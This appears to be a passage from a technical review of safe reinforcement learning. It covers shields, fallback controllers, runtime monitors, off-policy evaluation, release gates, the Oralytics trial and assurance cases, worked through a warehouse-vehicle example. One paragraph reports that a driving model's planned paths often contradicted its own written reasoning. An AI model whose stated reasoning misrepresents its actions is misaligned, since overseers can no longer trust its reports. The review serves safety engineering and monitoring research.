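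The gap between the baseline's cost and the limit determines how much the learner can explore. Suppose the baseline collides on a fraction c₀ of missions, the limit is d, and an untested policy might collide every time. If the vehicle uses the untested policy on a fraction p of missions, the average collision rate stays within the limit when

p ≤ (d − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

If the limit is collisions on 1% of missions and the baseline collides on 0.2%, p can be at most 0.8%, or one mission in 125. A baseline that collided on exactly 1% of missions would allow no exploration.

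It takes 299 missions without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the new policy also meets the 1% limit. At one exploratory mission in 125, this would take about 37,000 missions in total. The vehicle can reduce this number by using the new policy more often after each exploratory mission without a collision, as the upper bound on the policy's collision rate falls. It would abandon the policy after the first collision. If no collision occurs, this approach would need about 1,900 missions on average. In both cases, the limit applies only to the average over all missions, so it doesn't protect a person in the aisle during the first exploratory mission.

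SOOPER can instead switch to the baseline in the middle of a run. Before each action, it checks whether

C + γᵗ Q(sₜ,aₜ) < d

where C is the cost so far and Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and then following the baseline. For example, the delivery vehicle's limit is 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Without a discount, if it has spent 8 and the estimate is 9, it can go ahead, because 17 is below the limit. If it has spent 12 and the estimate is still 9, the baseline takes over.

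The learner trains inside its own model of the environment. Each run ends when the baseline would take over, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the baseline would have earned from that point. It therefore learns to avoid the handover only when it can do better than the baseline.

The guarantee requires a baseline that meets the limit under every plausible model and a learned model whose error estimates are correct. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a real race car that made 60 decisions per second and had to drive around three tyres. The baseline came from a simulator. In five repetitions, the car ended with roughly twice the baseline's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

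### Removing unsafe actions

A shield checks each action before the machine carries it out. To calculate which actions are safe enough, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, look h steps ahead. Let S_h(s,a) be the probability of staying safe for h steps after taking action a in state s, if the system takes the safest available actions from then on. It equals

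S_h(s,a) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) × max_a′ S_{h−1}(s′,a′)

where unsafe states count as 0 and, once no steps remain, safe states count as 1. The shield permits every action for which this probability is at least 1 − θ. If there is none, it permits those within a small margin κ of the safest.

On the wet floor from the earlier example, the vehicle's one-step safety probabilities are 0.99 for braking, 1 for steering and 0 for continuing. With θ = 0.05, the shield removes only "continue". If ice reduced the safety probability of braking to 0.90 and a narrow gap reduced that of steering to 0.60, no action would reach 0.95. With κ = 0.01, the vehicle would then have to brake.

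After removing an action, the shield rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, as top-k sampling does. In front of the ordinary pallet, it removes "continue" and divides the other probabilities by their sum, 0.995, which gives 0.73 for braking and 0.27 for steering.

This shield has no memory, so the risks it permits can add up. It allows braking on the wet floor every time, but a vehicle that always brakes there has a 63% chance of at least one collision in 100 encounters.

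A shield can also reduce an action's probability without removing it. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use the formula

π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) × P(safe|s,a) / Σ_b π(b|s) P(safe|s,b)

where π⁺ is the shielded policy. This suits uncertain sensors. If the sensors indicate a 90% probability that the object ahead is a pallet, continuing is safe with probability 0.1, and the formula makes it about ten times rarer. If there is a pallet every time, however, the vehicle still has a 39% chance of hitting one in 1,000 such encounters. *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024) presents these occasional unsafe actions as an advantage for learning, since the agent gets data about them. For a physical vehicle, that is an advantage only if people can tolerate the collisions.

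Controls such as steering angles can take any value in a range, so there is no list of actions from which to remove the unsafe ones. The method in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* scales down only movements towards a limit. For example, it would slow a vehicle as it approached a shelf but not as it moved away. The method builds on ATACOM, a framework that other researchers have used to fine-tune a real robot that plays air hockey.

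### What a shield does to learning

A shield can spoil training if the learning algorithm does not take it into account. After a run that earns less reward than the algorithm predicted, a policy-gradient update lowers the score of the action the vehicle took and slightly raises the scores of the others. If the algorithm uses the network's original probabilities, those others include "continue", so its score rises even though the shield kept the vehicle from trying it. When the predictions are too high, most runs fall short of them, and the network may end up giving its highest score to an action that only the shield prevents.

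Yang and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between the policy that collects the data and the policy the algorithm updates. The usual convergence proofs require the data-collecting policy to try every action the updated policy might take, and a shield that blocks actions violates this condition. They therefore calculate the update from the shielded probabilities. The score of "continue" then stays the same in this example, and training converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect. When that information is uncertain, the update can still favor a dangerous but high-reward action, so they add a penalty for the remaining risk.

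Neither version teaches the network to avoid a pallet without the shield. An engineer who removes the shield after training therefore has an untested policy. The validated version includes the shield and its thresholds as well as the network's parameters.

### Learning the shield as well

Calculating a shield normally requires the environment's transition probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues assume only that engineers know which transitions are possible. Their program counts how often each transition occurs, calculates a range for its probability, and updates the shield every 1,000 episodes. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits it.

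A cautious shield can block an action only because nobody has tried it, and the program then never collects the data that would show the action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let their agent pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of steps. When they restricted this choice to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of their five simulated environments. In the warehouse, picking at random from all actions on 5% of steps would make the vehicle continue into a pallet once in 60 encounters. Their method reduces accidents during training but does not guarantee that there are none.

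Each experiment was run 100 times, and unsafe episodes were counted during training. In most environments, agents with the learned shield had about as many unsafe episodes as agents with a shield calculated from the true probabilities. Agents without a shield generally had more, and the difference was still large at the end of training. In a task called gravity, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in 4.0% with one. The shield also reduced the average reward from 30.35 to 8.27, because the high-reward checkpoints were the dangerous ones.

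The results depended heavily on how far ahead the shield looked. In another task, called crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps.

| Steps of lookahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.16 |
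| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

With 75 steps of lookahead, the shield did not keep the agent off the risky road, and the agent could not change roads once it had set out. Looking further ahead is not always practical. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that engineers using the shields of Yang and colleagues would have to describe future transitions in the shield's logical rules, which can be cumbersome.

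*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) works without a model of the environment. It adds a risk budget to the state and uses a critic that predicts future costs to keep the actions safe in expectation. Its limit on the expected cost during training depends on the critic's accuracy, which may be poor in states the system has rarely visited. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields combined with learned policies mainly in small, discrete problems.

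### When the switch comes too late

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) tested an early shield in the video game Pac-Man, where players collect dots while ghosts chase them. The shield looked ten steps ahead, using a model of the ghosts' behavior learned from observation. Over 300 training episodes with one ghost, it raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts the player never won, with or without the shield. The ghosts could take more than ten steps to encircle the player, so by the time the shield detected the danger, there was no safe way out.

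Switching to a fallback controller has the same weakness. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend the Simplex architecture. A learned controller normally runs the machine while a monitor watches for danger, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over when necessary. The fallback protects people only if it can still prevent harm when it takes over.

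Suppose the vehicle drives at 2 metres per second and needs 2.5 metres to stop. It detects a pallet 3 metres ahead, but the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to react. The vehicle covers 0.6 metres in that time, so it needs 3.1 metres in all and hits the pallet at 0.4 metres per second. The monitor detects the danger and the fallback brakes correctly, but the switch comes too late. Engineers would have to lower the speed limit, speed up the monitor or detect pallets from further away. SOOPER's rule guards against late switching by counting the baseline's future cost before each action, but it relies on a correct estimate of that cost.

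A monitor can also switch too often. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the probability of a safety violation within a set number of steps and raises an alarm when that probability exceeds a threshold. Because the monitor receives only noisy observations, the method learns a range for each transition probability and uses the highest risk compatible with these ranges. If the true probabilities lie within them, the monitor's risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same observations.

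A cautious monitor can raise many false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor raises the alarm in 99% of dangerous encounters and 2% of harmless ones. The vehicle then gets about 20 false alarms for every real one. Each false alarm replaces the learned policy with the fallback, which reduces performance and leaves less data for learning. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more dangerous encounters.

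### Asking a person

A learner without a simulator or a safe baseline can ask a supervisor what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure success by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because one catastrophe outweighs any number of good decisions. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

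They prove that in general an agent either asks the supervisor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can do better if the supervisor's answers carry over to similar situations and the supervisor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn. The agent then follows what it has learned in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. Over a long enough period, the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero, and so does the total risk it adds to the supervisor's own. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend this result to agents that must also earn a high reward and are not reset after an error.

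Both results depend on the agent recognizing when a situation is unfamiliar. A pallet of transparent crates looks almost like an empty aisle to the vehicle's sensors. The vehicle has driven down empty aisles thousands of times, so it would continue without asking.

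## How can changes in a live policy be detected and approved?

When a vehicle learns online, its engineers need to know when the running policy no longer matches the validated version, and they need a procedure for deciding whether a changed policy may replace that version. Collisions are the clearest sign of a harmful change, but relying on them means detecting the change slowly and only after accidents have happened.

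### What to watch

The single update worked through earlier cut the probability of braking at an ordinary pallet from 73% to 56% and raised the probability of continuing from 0.49% to 0.55%. Engineers can detect such changes earliest by running every new version on a fixed set of thousands of complete, saved network inputs and comparing its action probabilities with those of the validated version. The comparison involves no sampling, so even the small rise in "continue" shows up before the vehicle moves. Each dangerous action needs its own limit in each state, as well as a limit on the average. The comparison cannot reveal changes in states that nobody saved. It also misses worn brakes or a new kind of plastic wrap, because the saved inputs stay the same.

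Changes in behavior rates take longer to detect. If the fleet meets 100 pallets a day, a sequential test that looks for this drop in braking needs about 50 encounters, or half a day. The rate can also change because the warehouse has changed, for instance if workers leave pallets in wider aisles where steering is easier. If the policy's action probabilities in the fixed test states have not changed, the change in the rate probably came from outside the policy.

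A change takes longest to detect from outcomes. The same kind of test would need about 100,000 encounters to detect the rise in collisions, which would take almost three years and involve some 540 collisions. Engineers still have to record outcomes, because worn brakes may change where the vehicle stops without changing its inputs or choices. Measuring how far from the pallet it stops gives an earlier warning than counting collisions.

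A fourth kind of monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs and can raise an alarm at the first strange pallet. One common design trains a network to compress and reconstruct sensor readings, then treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that a reading is unlike the training data. Such monitors detect both changes in the environment and updates that lead the vehicle into new places. But they measure how unfamiliar an input is rather than how dangerous it is, so they would miss transparent crates that look like an empty aisle.

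Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, survey monitors of this kind and test another signal, whether a driving model's planned path matches the reasoning it wrote out beforehand. They examined 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA. A third of the written reasons were unreliable, mostly because they relied on something the camera images did not support. Among the 100 reliable ones, the path failed to match the stated maneuver in 26 cases. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the other 74. Nine unsafe paths are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the automatic version of the check raised many false alarms. However, the check has the advantage of needing no record of how an earlier version behaved.

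### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once. Operators who test each day's data separately have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Testing all the data collected so far each day lowers this chance, but it still grows with the number of checks. It is 19% with ten equally spaced checks and 37% with 100, and a false alarm is certain if the checks never stop.

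Sequential change detection allows for the repetition. The best-known method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), updates a number W after every encounter:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ln(p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)))

Here p₀ is the probability of the observed action x_t under the validated policy, and p₁ is its probability after the change the engineers want to detect. In the braking example, W falls by 0.25 each time the vehicle brakes and rises by 0.47 each time it does something else. Without the floor at zero, months of normal driving would push W far below zero, and after a real change W would have to rise all the way back before anyone noticed.

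If the alarm sounds when W reaches 9.2, false alarms are on average at least 10,000 encounters apart, which is 100 days for this fleet. After a real change, the alarm takes about 150 encounters to sound. Lowering the threshold to 4.6 halves that delay, but the guaranteed average interval between false alarms falls to 100 encounters, or one day.

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. An anytime-valid test limits the probability of ever raising one, however often anyone checks. One such test is the running score for comparing two policies, which allows a tester to stop when the score reaches 20.

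### Monitoring a safety proof in service

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* applies such a test to a safety proof. A barrier certificate gives every state a risk score B that must not rise on average. After each step, the monitor calculates the change δ in B and multiplies a running score M, which starts at 1, by

1 + λδ

where λ is the size of a bet that B will rise. The monitor fixes λ before the step, using only past data, and keeps it between 0 and 1/B so that M cannot become negative. If the certificate holds, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α during an episode is at most α, so for a 5% limit the alarm sounds at 20.

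The simplest strategy always bets 1/B. M then equals the current risk score B divided by its starting value, so a run that starts at 0.1 raises an alarm only when B reaches 2. An unsafe state may score only 1, so the alarm could come too late. The method's adaptive strategy divides a sum of recent changes by a sum of their squares, giving older changes less weight, and bets nothing when the first sum is negative. Suppose B repeatedly rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and falls back. The simple strategy never gets M above 2. A strategy that bet 1/B on every rise and nothing on every fall would double M with each rise and pass 20 on the fifth. The adaptive strategy does less well because it responds to a rise only after the rise has begun.

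In simulations of 400 steps with a valid certificate, the adaptive strategy raised false alarms in at most 0.9% of runs from any starting state, and the simple strategy in at most 4.8%. In another system, a disturbance introduced from step 100 onwards made the certificate invalid. Alarm rates then rose above 5% for 82% of starting states with the adaptive strategy and for 18% with the simple one.

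Another test applied the monitor to a learned policy for a robot arm. The policy performed three tasks under six faults, such as reversed movement commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. Stopping the arm when the monitor raised an alarm reduced that number to 19. In some of the remaining cases, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up for an alarm. The share of completed tasks fell slightly with stopping, from 6.7% to 5.6%.

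The good result on the robot depended on using a lower alarm threshold early in each run. This setting guarantees that no more than 27% of fault-free runs raise an alarm, although none did in the experiment. With a constant threshold and a guaranteed limit of 10%, 40 runs ended outside the workspace, compared with 19 when the threshold was lower early on.

An alarm means that the data contradict the certificate, but the system may still be safe. In the disturbed system, 47% of runs raised an alarm and none became unsafe. The evidence resets to 1 at the start of every episode, so a thousand episodes with a valid certificate could produce 50 false alarms, while a drift too slight to show within one episode might never raise any. The guarantee assumes that the policy stays fixed during an episode, so a vehicle that learns online would have to update its policy only between missions.

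### Judging a new policy from old records

Monitoring detects a change after it has gone live. Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's performance beforehand, from records of the old one. For n recorded runs with returns G_i, the basic estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ_i G_i × Π_t [ π_new(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t) ]

The product is the weight of run i, which measures how many times as probable the run would have been under the new policy as under the old one. The environment's probabilities cancel out, so the engineers need no model of the warehouse. Suppose the old policy hit 49 pallets in 10,000 encounters, and the update makes "continue" 1.11 times as probable. Each collision then gets a weight of 1.11, and the new policy's estimated collision rate is 0.54%.

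The old policy must give a probability above zero to every action that the new one might take. A vehicle that runs with sampling switched off brakes at every ordinary pallet, so its records contain nothing about steering there. If the new policy brakes 56% of the time, each recorded encounter gets a weight of 0.56, and the formula in effect assigns zero reward to the other 44%. Engineers can detect this problem because the weights should average about 1, not 0.56.

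The log has to record each probability as it was when the policy acted, after any temperature setting, cut-off or shield was applied, because it may be impossible to calculate later. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes one deployment of HeartSteps, an app that suggests physical activity. When step counts arrived late, the algorithm used estimates instead. The true counts later overwrote the estimates, so the researchers could no longer reconstruct the decisions.

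Long tasks weaken the method because the ratios multiply. If each step's ratio is 1.1, the weight after 100 steps is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. Because weights average 1 under the old policy, at most one run in 13,800 can have a weight that large. A log of 1,000 runs will probably contain no such run, and if it contains one, that run will dominate the estimate.

A standard rule of thumb divides the number of logged runs by the average squared weight to find how many runs of the new policy the log is equivalent to. For the update at the pallet, 1,000 runs with one encounter each are equivalent to 880 runs of the new policy. With ten encounters each, they are equivalent to 280. With 100 each, the divisor is about 344,000, so the log is equivalent to much less than one run. Estimates that use a learned model of the environment avoid the long product but are affected by the model's errors.

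### A rule for approving improvements

High-confidence policy improvement turns the estimate into a rule. Engineers approve the new policy only if

V̂ − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) > V_current

where V_current is the current policy's average return, b is the largest possible weighted return of a run, and δ is the accepted probability of approving a policy that is no better. The rule assumes independent runs and returns that are never negative.

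Suppose a health app decides whether to send a prompt, and each decision counts as a separate run with a result scored from 0 to 1. If both policies send a prompt with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, no weight exceeds 4. With δ = 5%, the app needs about 26,600 decisions before the rule can approve an estimated improvement of 0.03. With weights of up to 13,800, it would need more than 300 billion runs. Tighter bounds exist, but they would not make the method practical with weights that large.

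Capping the weights reduces the number of runs needed. When the formula estimates a return, a cap can only make the new policy look worse than it is, so a wrong decision is more likely to be a rejection than an approval. If engineers use the capped formula to estimate a collision rate, the cap makes the new policy look safer than it is, so they should estimate the rate of collision-free runs instead.

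The confidence level also assumes one attempt on fresh data. If engineers test 20 candidates, none of them an improvement, on separate logs at the 5% level, the chance of approving at least one can be as high as 64%. Testing a candidate on the log used to train it is worse, because training has already fitted the candidate to whatever seemed to work in that log. The rule concerns average return, so engineers need a second condition for harm, such as an upper limit on the collision rate.

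### From frozen candidate to release

A release gate separates learning from acting. The live policy stays fixed while a copy learns from its records. Now and then, engineers freeze the copy as a candidate, giving its parameters, sampling settings, shield and software a single version number. The candidate then goes through these steps:

1. Engineers compare its action probabilities with the live version's on the fixed test states.
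2. They run the test scenarios, including every scenario that an earlier version failed.
3. They estimate its return and its rate of harm from the logs, if the tasks are short enough.
4. They run it in shadow mode, where it receives live inputs and computes actions that the vehicle does not carry out.
5. They install it on a few vehicles and monitor those with a sequential test.
6. They promote it to the whole fleet or roll back to the old version.

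Shadow mode shows what the candidate would do only in states that the old policy visits, so a limited release is needed to see where the candidate's own choices lead. The limited release also reduces the damage a bad candidate can do. If the candidate hits 20% of the pallets it encounters, a fleet of 50 vehicles with 100 encounters a day between them would have about 20 collisions on the first day, while two vehicles would have about one.

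Rolling back quickly requires the old version to be installed and compatible with the current software, and somebody has to decide beforehand which results will trigger a rollback. The engineers must also correct the reward or remove the data that caused the fault. Otherwise, the next candidate will learn the same fault.

The source of the evidence determines how much of this fits into a cycle as short as Cursor's five hours. Engineers can speed up simulation by adding computers. If a simulated run takes 10 seconds, 17 simulators can complete 29,956 runs in five hours. Evidence from the warehouse takes longer, because the two vehicles in the limited release would together meet only about one pallet in five hours and would need 75 days for 299 encounters. The whole fleet would need three days, but every vehicle would be running the unproven version. A service with millions of users collects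 live data much faster, but some outcomes, such as regret over bad advice, still take longer than five hours to appear. If approval depends on such an outcome, the cycle must last at least as long as the outcome takes to appear.

Frequent releases also give the gate more chances to fail. A five-hour cycle produces about 1,750 candidates a year. If 2% are harmful and the gate stops 95% of those, about two harmful versions a year will still reach the fleet.

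### The Oralytics trial

Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth well, learned online in a registered clinical trial described in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each took part for 70 days and used a toothbrush with built-in sensors. The algorithm decided whether to send a prompt an hour before each person's usual morning and evening brushing times, for a total of 140 decisions per person.

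The algorithm used a linear model to estimate how much a prompt would help, based on the time of day, recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before. The reward was based on the seconds of good brushing, minus a penalty for prompting people who had already had many prompts. Every Sunday, the algorithm updated the model with pooled data from all participants. No one approved each week's new policy. The team wanted the algorithm to run without intervention because changing it by hand during the trial would have made it hard for other scientists to know what treatment the participants had received.

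What the team fixed in advance was the range of the probabilities. If x is the predicted benefit of a prompt, the probability of sending one is the average, over the model's uncertainty about x, of

ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / (1 + c e^(−bx))^k

where b, c and k set the shape of the curve. However confident the model becomes, the probability stays between L_min and L_max. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) used limits of 0.1 and 0.9 in its simulations for the project. In MiWaves, a similar trial that aimed to reduce cannabis use, the limits were 0.2 and 0.8, according to *reBandit* (2024). Such limits keep every action in the log, as off-policy evaluation requires, and let the algorithm go on learning. In return, some people get prompts that the model considers useless.

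*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible faults into three levels. Red faults harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, for example by sending far too many prompts. Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or from choosing actions properly. Green faults only need documenting, so that analysts can allow for them later. The software sent an email when it detected a fault, and staff checked a dashboard daily.

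The team also prepared three fallbacks. Every morning, the system sent each phone a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, so a phone that received no new schedule could follow the old one. If the system failed to build a schedule, it chose each action at random, sending a prompt with probability 0.5. If data were missing or malformed, the algorithm stored them but left them out of its updates. All three came into use:

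| Date | Fault | People affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 30, 2023 | Database could not be read | 1 | Random, probability 0.5 |
| Nov 16–17, 2023 | Learning service down | 23 | Last schedule on the phone |
| Nov 17, 2023 | Database could not be read | 1 | Random, probability 0.5 |
| Nov 25–30, 2023 | No data on app use | 1 | Data left out of updates |
| Dec 15–16, 2023 | No data on app use | 1 | Data left out of updates |
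| Jan 24–25, 2024 | Learning service down | 24 | Last schedule on the phone |
| Feb 21, 2024 | Database could not be read | 5 | Random, probability 0.5 |

The random fallback suits this app because either action is acceptable and the log still records a known probability for the action taken. A vehicle that chose at random between braking, steering and continuing would hit about a third of the pallets in its path, so its fallback must be a specific safe action.

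The automatic checks missed some faults. Early in the trial, staff noticed on the dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The learning algorithm was working properly, but another program had not waited long enough for the algorithm's output and had sent some phones blank schedules. Engineers fixed this on the next business day. A separate engineering fault spoiled the saved data of seven participants, which left 72 for the analysis.

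Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, report that monitoring in the Oralytics and MiWaves trials never detected an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside the limits. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants without passing the change to the algorithm, and one person received the action meant for another. In both trials, the checks on learning covered technical failures such as malformed data, but not shifts in the data or a badly chosen starting model. They would therefore have passed an algorithm that ran without errors while learning the wrong thing.

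It is only partly clear whether Oralytics learned the right lesson. For each of 16 kinds of situation, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times as if prompts had no effect in that situation, then compared the results with the real trial. The algorithm apparently learned that a prompt helps in the evening if someone has been brushing poorly, has had few prompts and has not opened the app. It also apparently learned that a prompt does not help in the morning if someone already brushes well, has had several prompts and uses the app. In a third situation, the model's confidence in prompts grew during the trial, which would look like progress to someone who saw only the learning curve, but it grew about as much in simulations where prompts had no effect.

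### Approving the algorithm instead of each update

The workflow that Ghosh and colleagues drew from Oralytics, MiWaves and HeartSteps includes checks on the learning algorithm as a whole before deployment, rather than on each later update to the policy. Researchers first compare candidate algorithms in a "digital twin", a simulation built from earlier participants' data, and vary the size of the treatment effects, the differences between people and the amount of missing data. They then connect the chosen algorithm to the rest of the system, feed it artificial inputs and run a pilot with a few people (10 in Oralytics). After the full deployment, they use the analysis to develop the next version.

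Ghosh and colleagues recommend keeping development software separate from the live system, so that a half-tested change cannot slip in, and recording the version behind every decision. During the MiWaves pilot, developers found that the algorithm was getting the time of day wrong. They fixed and tested the code and released it under a new version number, so analysts could tell which decisions came before the fix. The Oralytics and MiWaves teams also recalculated each update from the stored data and checked that it gave the same model parameters. This check can reveal corrupted data or an unrecorded code change, but not whether an update is harmful.

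Approving the algorithm once is reasonable if no update it could make would do serious harm. At worst, an Oralytics update within the limits could lead to too many or too few prompts. Similar limits would not protect a warehouse, because a minimum probability of 0.1 for every action would make the vehicle drive into about one pallet in ten. Its engineers would have to remove the "continue" action or check each update.

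The approval is also only as reliable as the simulation behind it. Trella and colleagues built a simulation from the trial data to help design a second phase. It assumes that a prompt never makes anyone brush less, because they considered the opposite nonsensical. An algorithm that annoyed people into brushing less would therefore look harmless in the simulation, and only the records of real participants could reveal the harm.

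## What do assurance cases and regulators require?

The Oralytics team could approve its algorithm once because it had reason to believe that no later update would do serious harm. An assurance case sets out such reasons as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim rests on narrower claims, which rest on test results, proofs and measurements. An assessor can then challenge one particular step instead of accepting or rejecting all the test reports together.

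For the warehouse vehicle, the top claim could be that over the next year it will hit fewer than one ordinary pallet in 10,000.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy meets the limit in simulation | At most 3 collisions in 77,600 encounters | Start positions unlike those in service |
| The simulator matches the warehouse | Measured stopping distances and sensor readings | A wet floor or a new kind of plastic wrap |
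| The running policy is the validated version | Checks on parameters, temperature and software | An online update |
| Staff will notice changed conditions in time | Alarm delays measured with planted faults | A change that no monitor measures |

If the engineers had 95% confidence in each claim, they could count on only 80% confidence that all four hold, because the four 5% chances of error can add up to 20%. Only the first claim has a numerical confidence level. The others depend partly on judgment, so the precise test statistic can make the whole argument look stronger than it is.

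### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building assurance cases for supervised learning. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL and demonstrated it on their simulated delivery vehicle. Each stage produces a written argument and a technical result, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure.

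1. Safety scoping derives the policy's requirements from the hazards of the whole system. A hazard and operability study found that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could put the vehicle's load at substantial risk. The collision limit also protects staff, who face danger when they retrieve a damaged vehicle.
2. Safety requirements assurance translates those requirements into terms that engineers can build to. An object detector, for instance, needs acceptable rates of missed objects and false alarms. The delivery policy controls the whole vehicle, so its requirements stayed as they were.
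3. Data management normally produces datasets. A reinforcement-learning policy generates its own data, so this stage instead produces plans for training, internal testing and independent verification.
4. Model learning covers the reward function, the training and the developers' own tests.
5. Model verification hands the policy to the independent verification team.
6. Model deployment tests the policy inside the complete system and starts a log of its errors.

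The third stage differs most from the original method. AMLAS requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and Imrie and colleagues apply the same four criteria to a simulator. The simulator's sensor readings must resemble the real machine's, its physics must be right, training must revisit important states often enough, and the simulated situations must cover the operating environment. The delivery vehicle's training plan placed every object at random. It also let episodes run for 500 steps, twice as long as the vehicle's energy would last, to give the policy more time to explore.

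The developers trained a deterministic policy, so the probabilities in the requirements come from the random placement of objects, not from sampled actions. For a stochastic policy, the test and verification plans would also have to specify the sampling temperature and how many times to repeat each scenario.

In 1,000 internal trials, the policy succeeded on 60.2% of missions, spent an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones and collided on a reported 7.56% of missions. The developers took this as a pass. The verification team ran its own trials and built a Markov chain whose states recorded the vehicle's progress, its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The team estimated the transition probabilities from another 5,000 trials and used the model checker PRISM to calculate a success rate of 60.4%, an average of 17.52 steps in unsafe zones and a collision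 rate of 5.8%.

This agreement between model and tests is weaker evidence than it seems. If the transition probabilities are simply the observed frequencies, the same share of runs enters each state in the chain as in the data. So if all 5,000 trials ran to the end, the 60.4% is just their success rate. In that case, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above about 59.3%, which does not establish the required 60%. Imrie and colleagues suggest also using such a model to find behaviours that help explain the test results, such as keeping close to objects on certain routes.

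An assessor would also have to query two details in the record. A collision rate of 7.56% would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials, which is not a whole number. The labels on the two probability formulas are also swapped, so as printed they require a collision on at least 60% of missions and success on no more than 10%. The reported results fit the intended meaning, but a model checker would have checked whatever formula it was given, so the translation from safety requirement to formula needs its own evidence.

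The policy never reached the sixth stage. It failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the third stage. They suggest that if a later version failed in deployment, the team might add a shield that replaces the policy's action with a predefined safe one. Adding the shield would change the validated version, so verification would have to start again.

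AMLAS-RL covers further training on the physical machine before release and applies the same four tests to the data from that training. It has no stage for a policy that keeps learning in service. Applied strictly to such a policy, it would require every update to go through verification again.

### Finding the hazards of an end-to-end policy

A requirement can protect people only from hazards that somebody has identified. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established method of hazard analysis, starts from a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system. Analysts then ask how each control action could be unsafe. STPA is difficult to apply to a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands, because the network has no separate components to put in the diagram.

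Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, present an adaptation called RL-STPA. Analysts divide the policy's task into subtasks and treat these as the missing control elements. For each one, they consider four kinds of unsafe action, which for the warehouse vehicle could look like this:

- The vehicle does not brake for a pallet.
- It steers when there is no gap.
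- It brakes too late.
- It starts braking but stops too soon.

The last kind matters especially for a stochastic policy, because a vehicle that draws a new action ten times a second can start to brake and then draw "continue" a tenth of a second later. A test that records only the first action would miss the change.

Senczyszyn and colleagues look for such actions by disturbing the policy in simulation. They hide part of the state, add noise to sensors and actions, delay inputs and change the environment. Their example is a drone that must keep a minimum distance from obstacles. It succeeded in 100% of runs under normal conditions, 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. After they added wind to training, success in wind rose to 95%.

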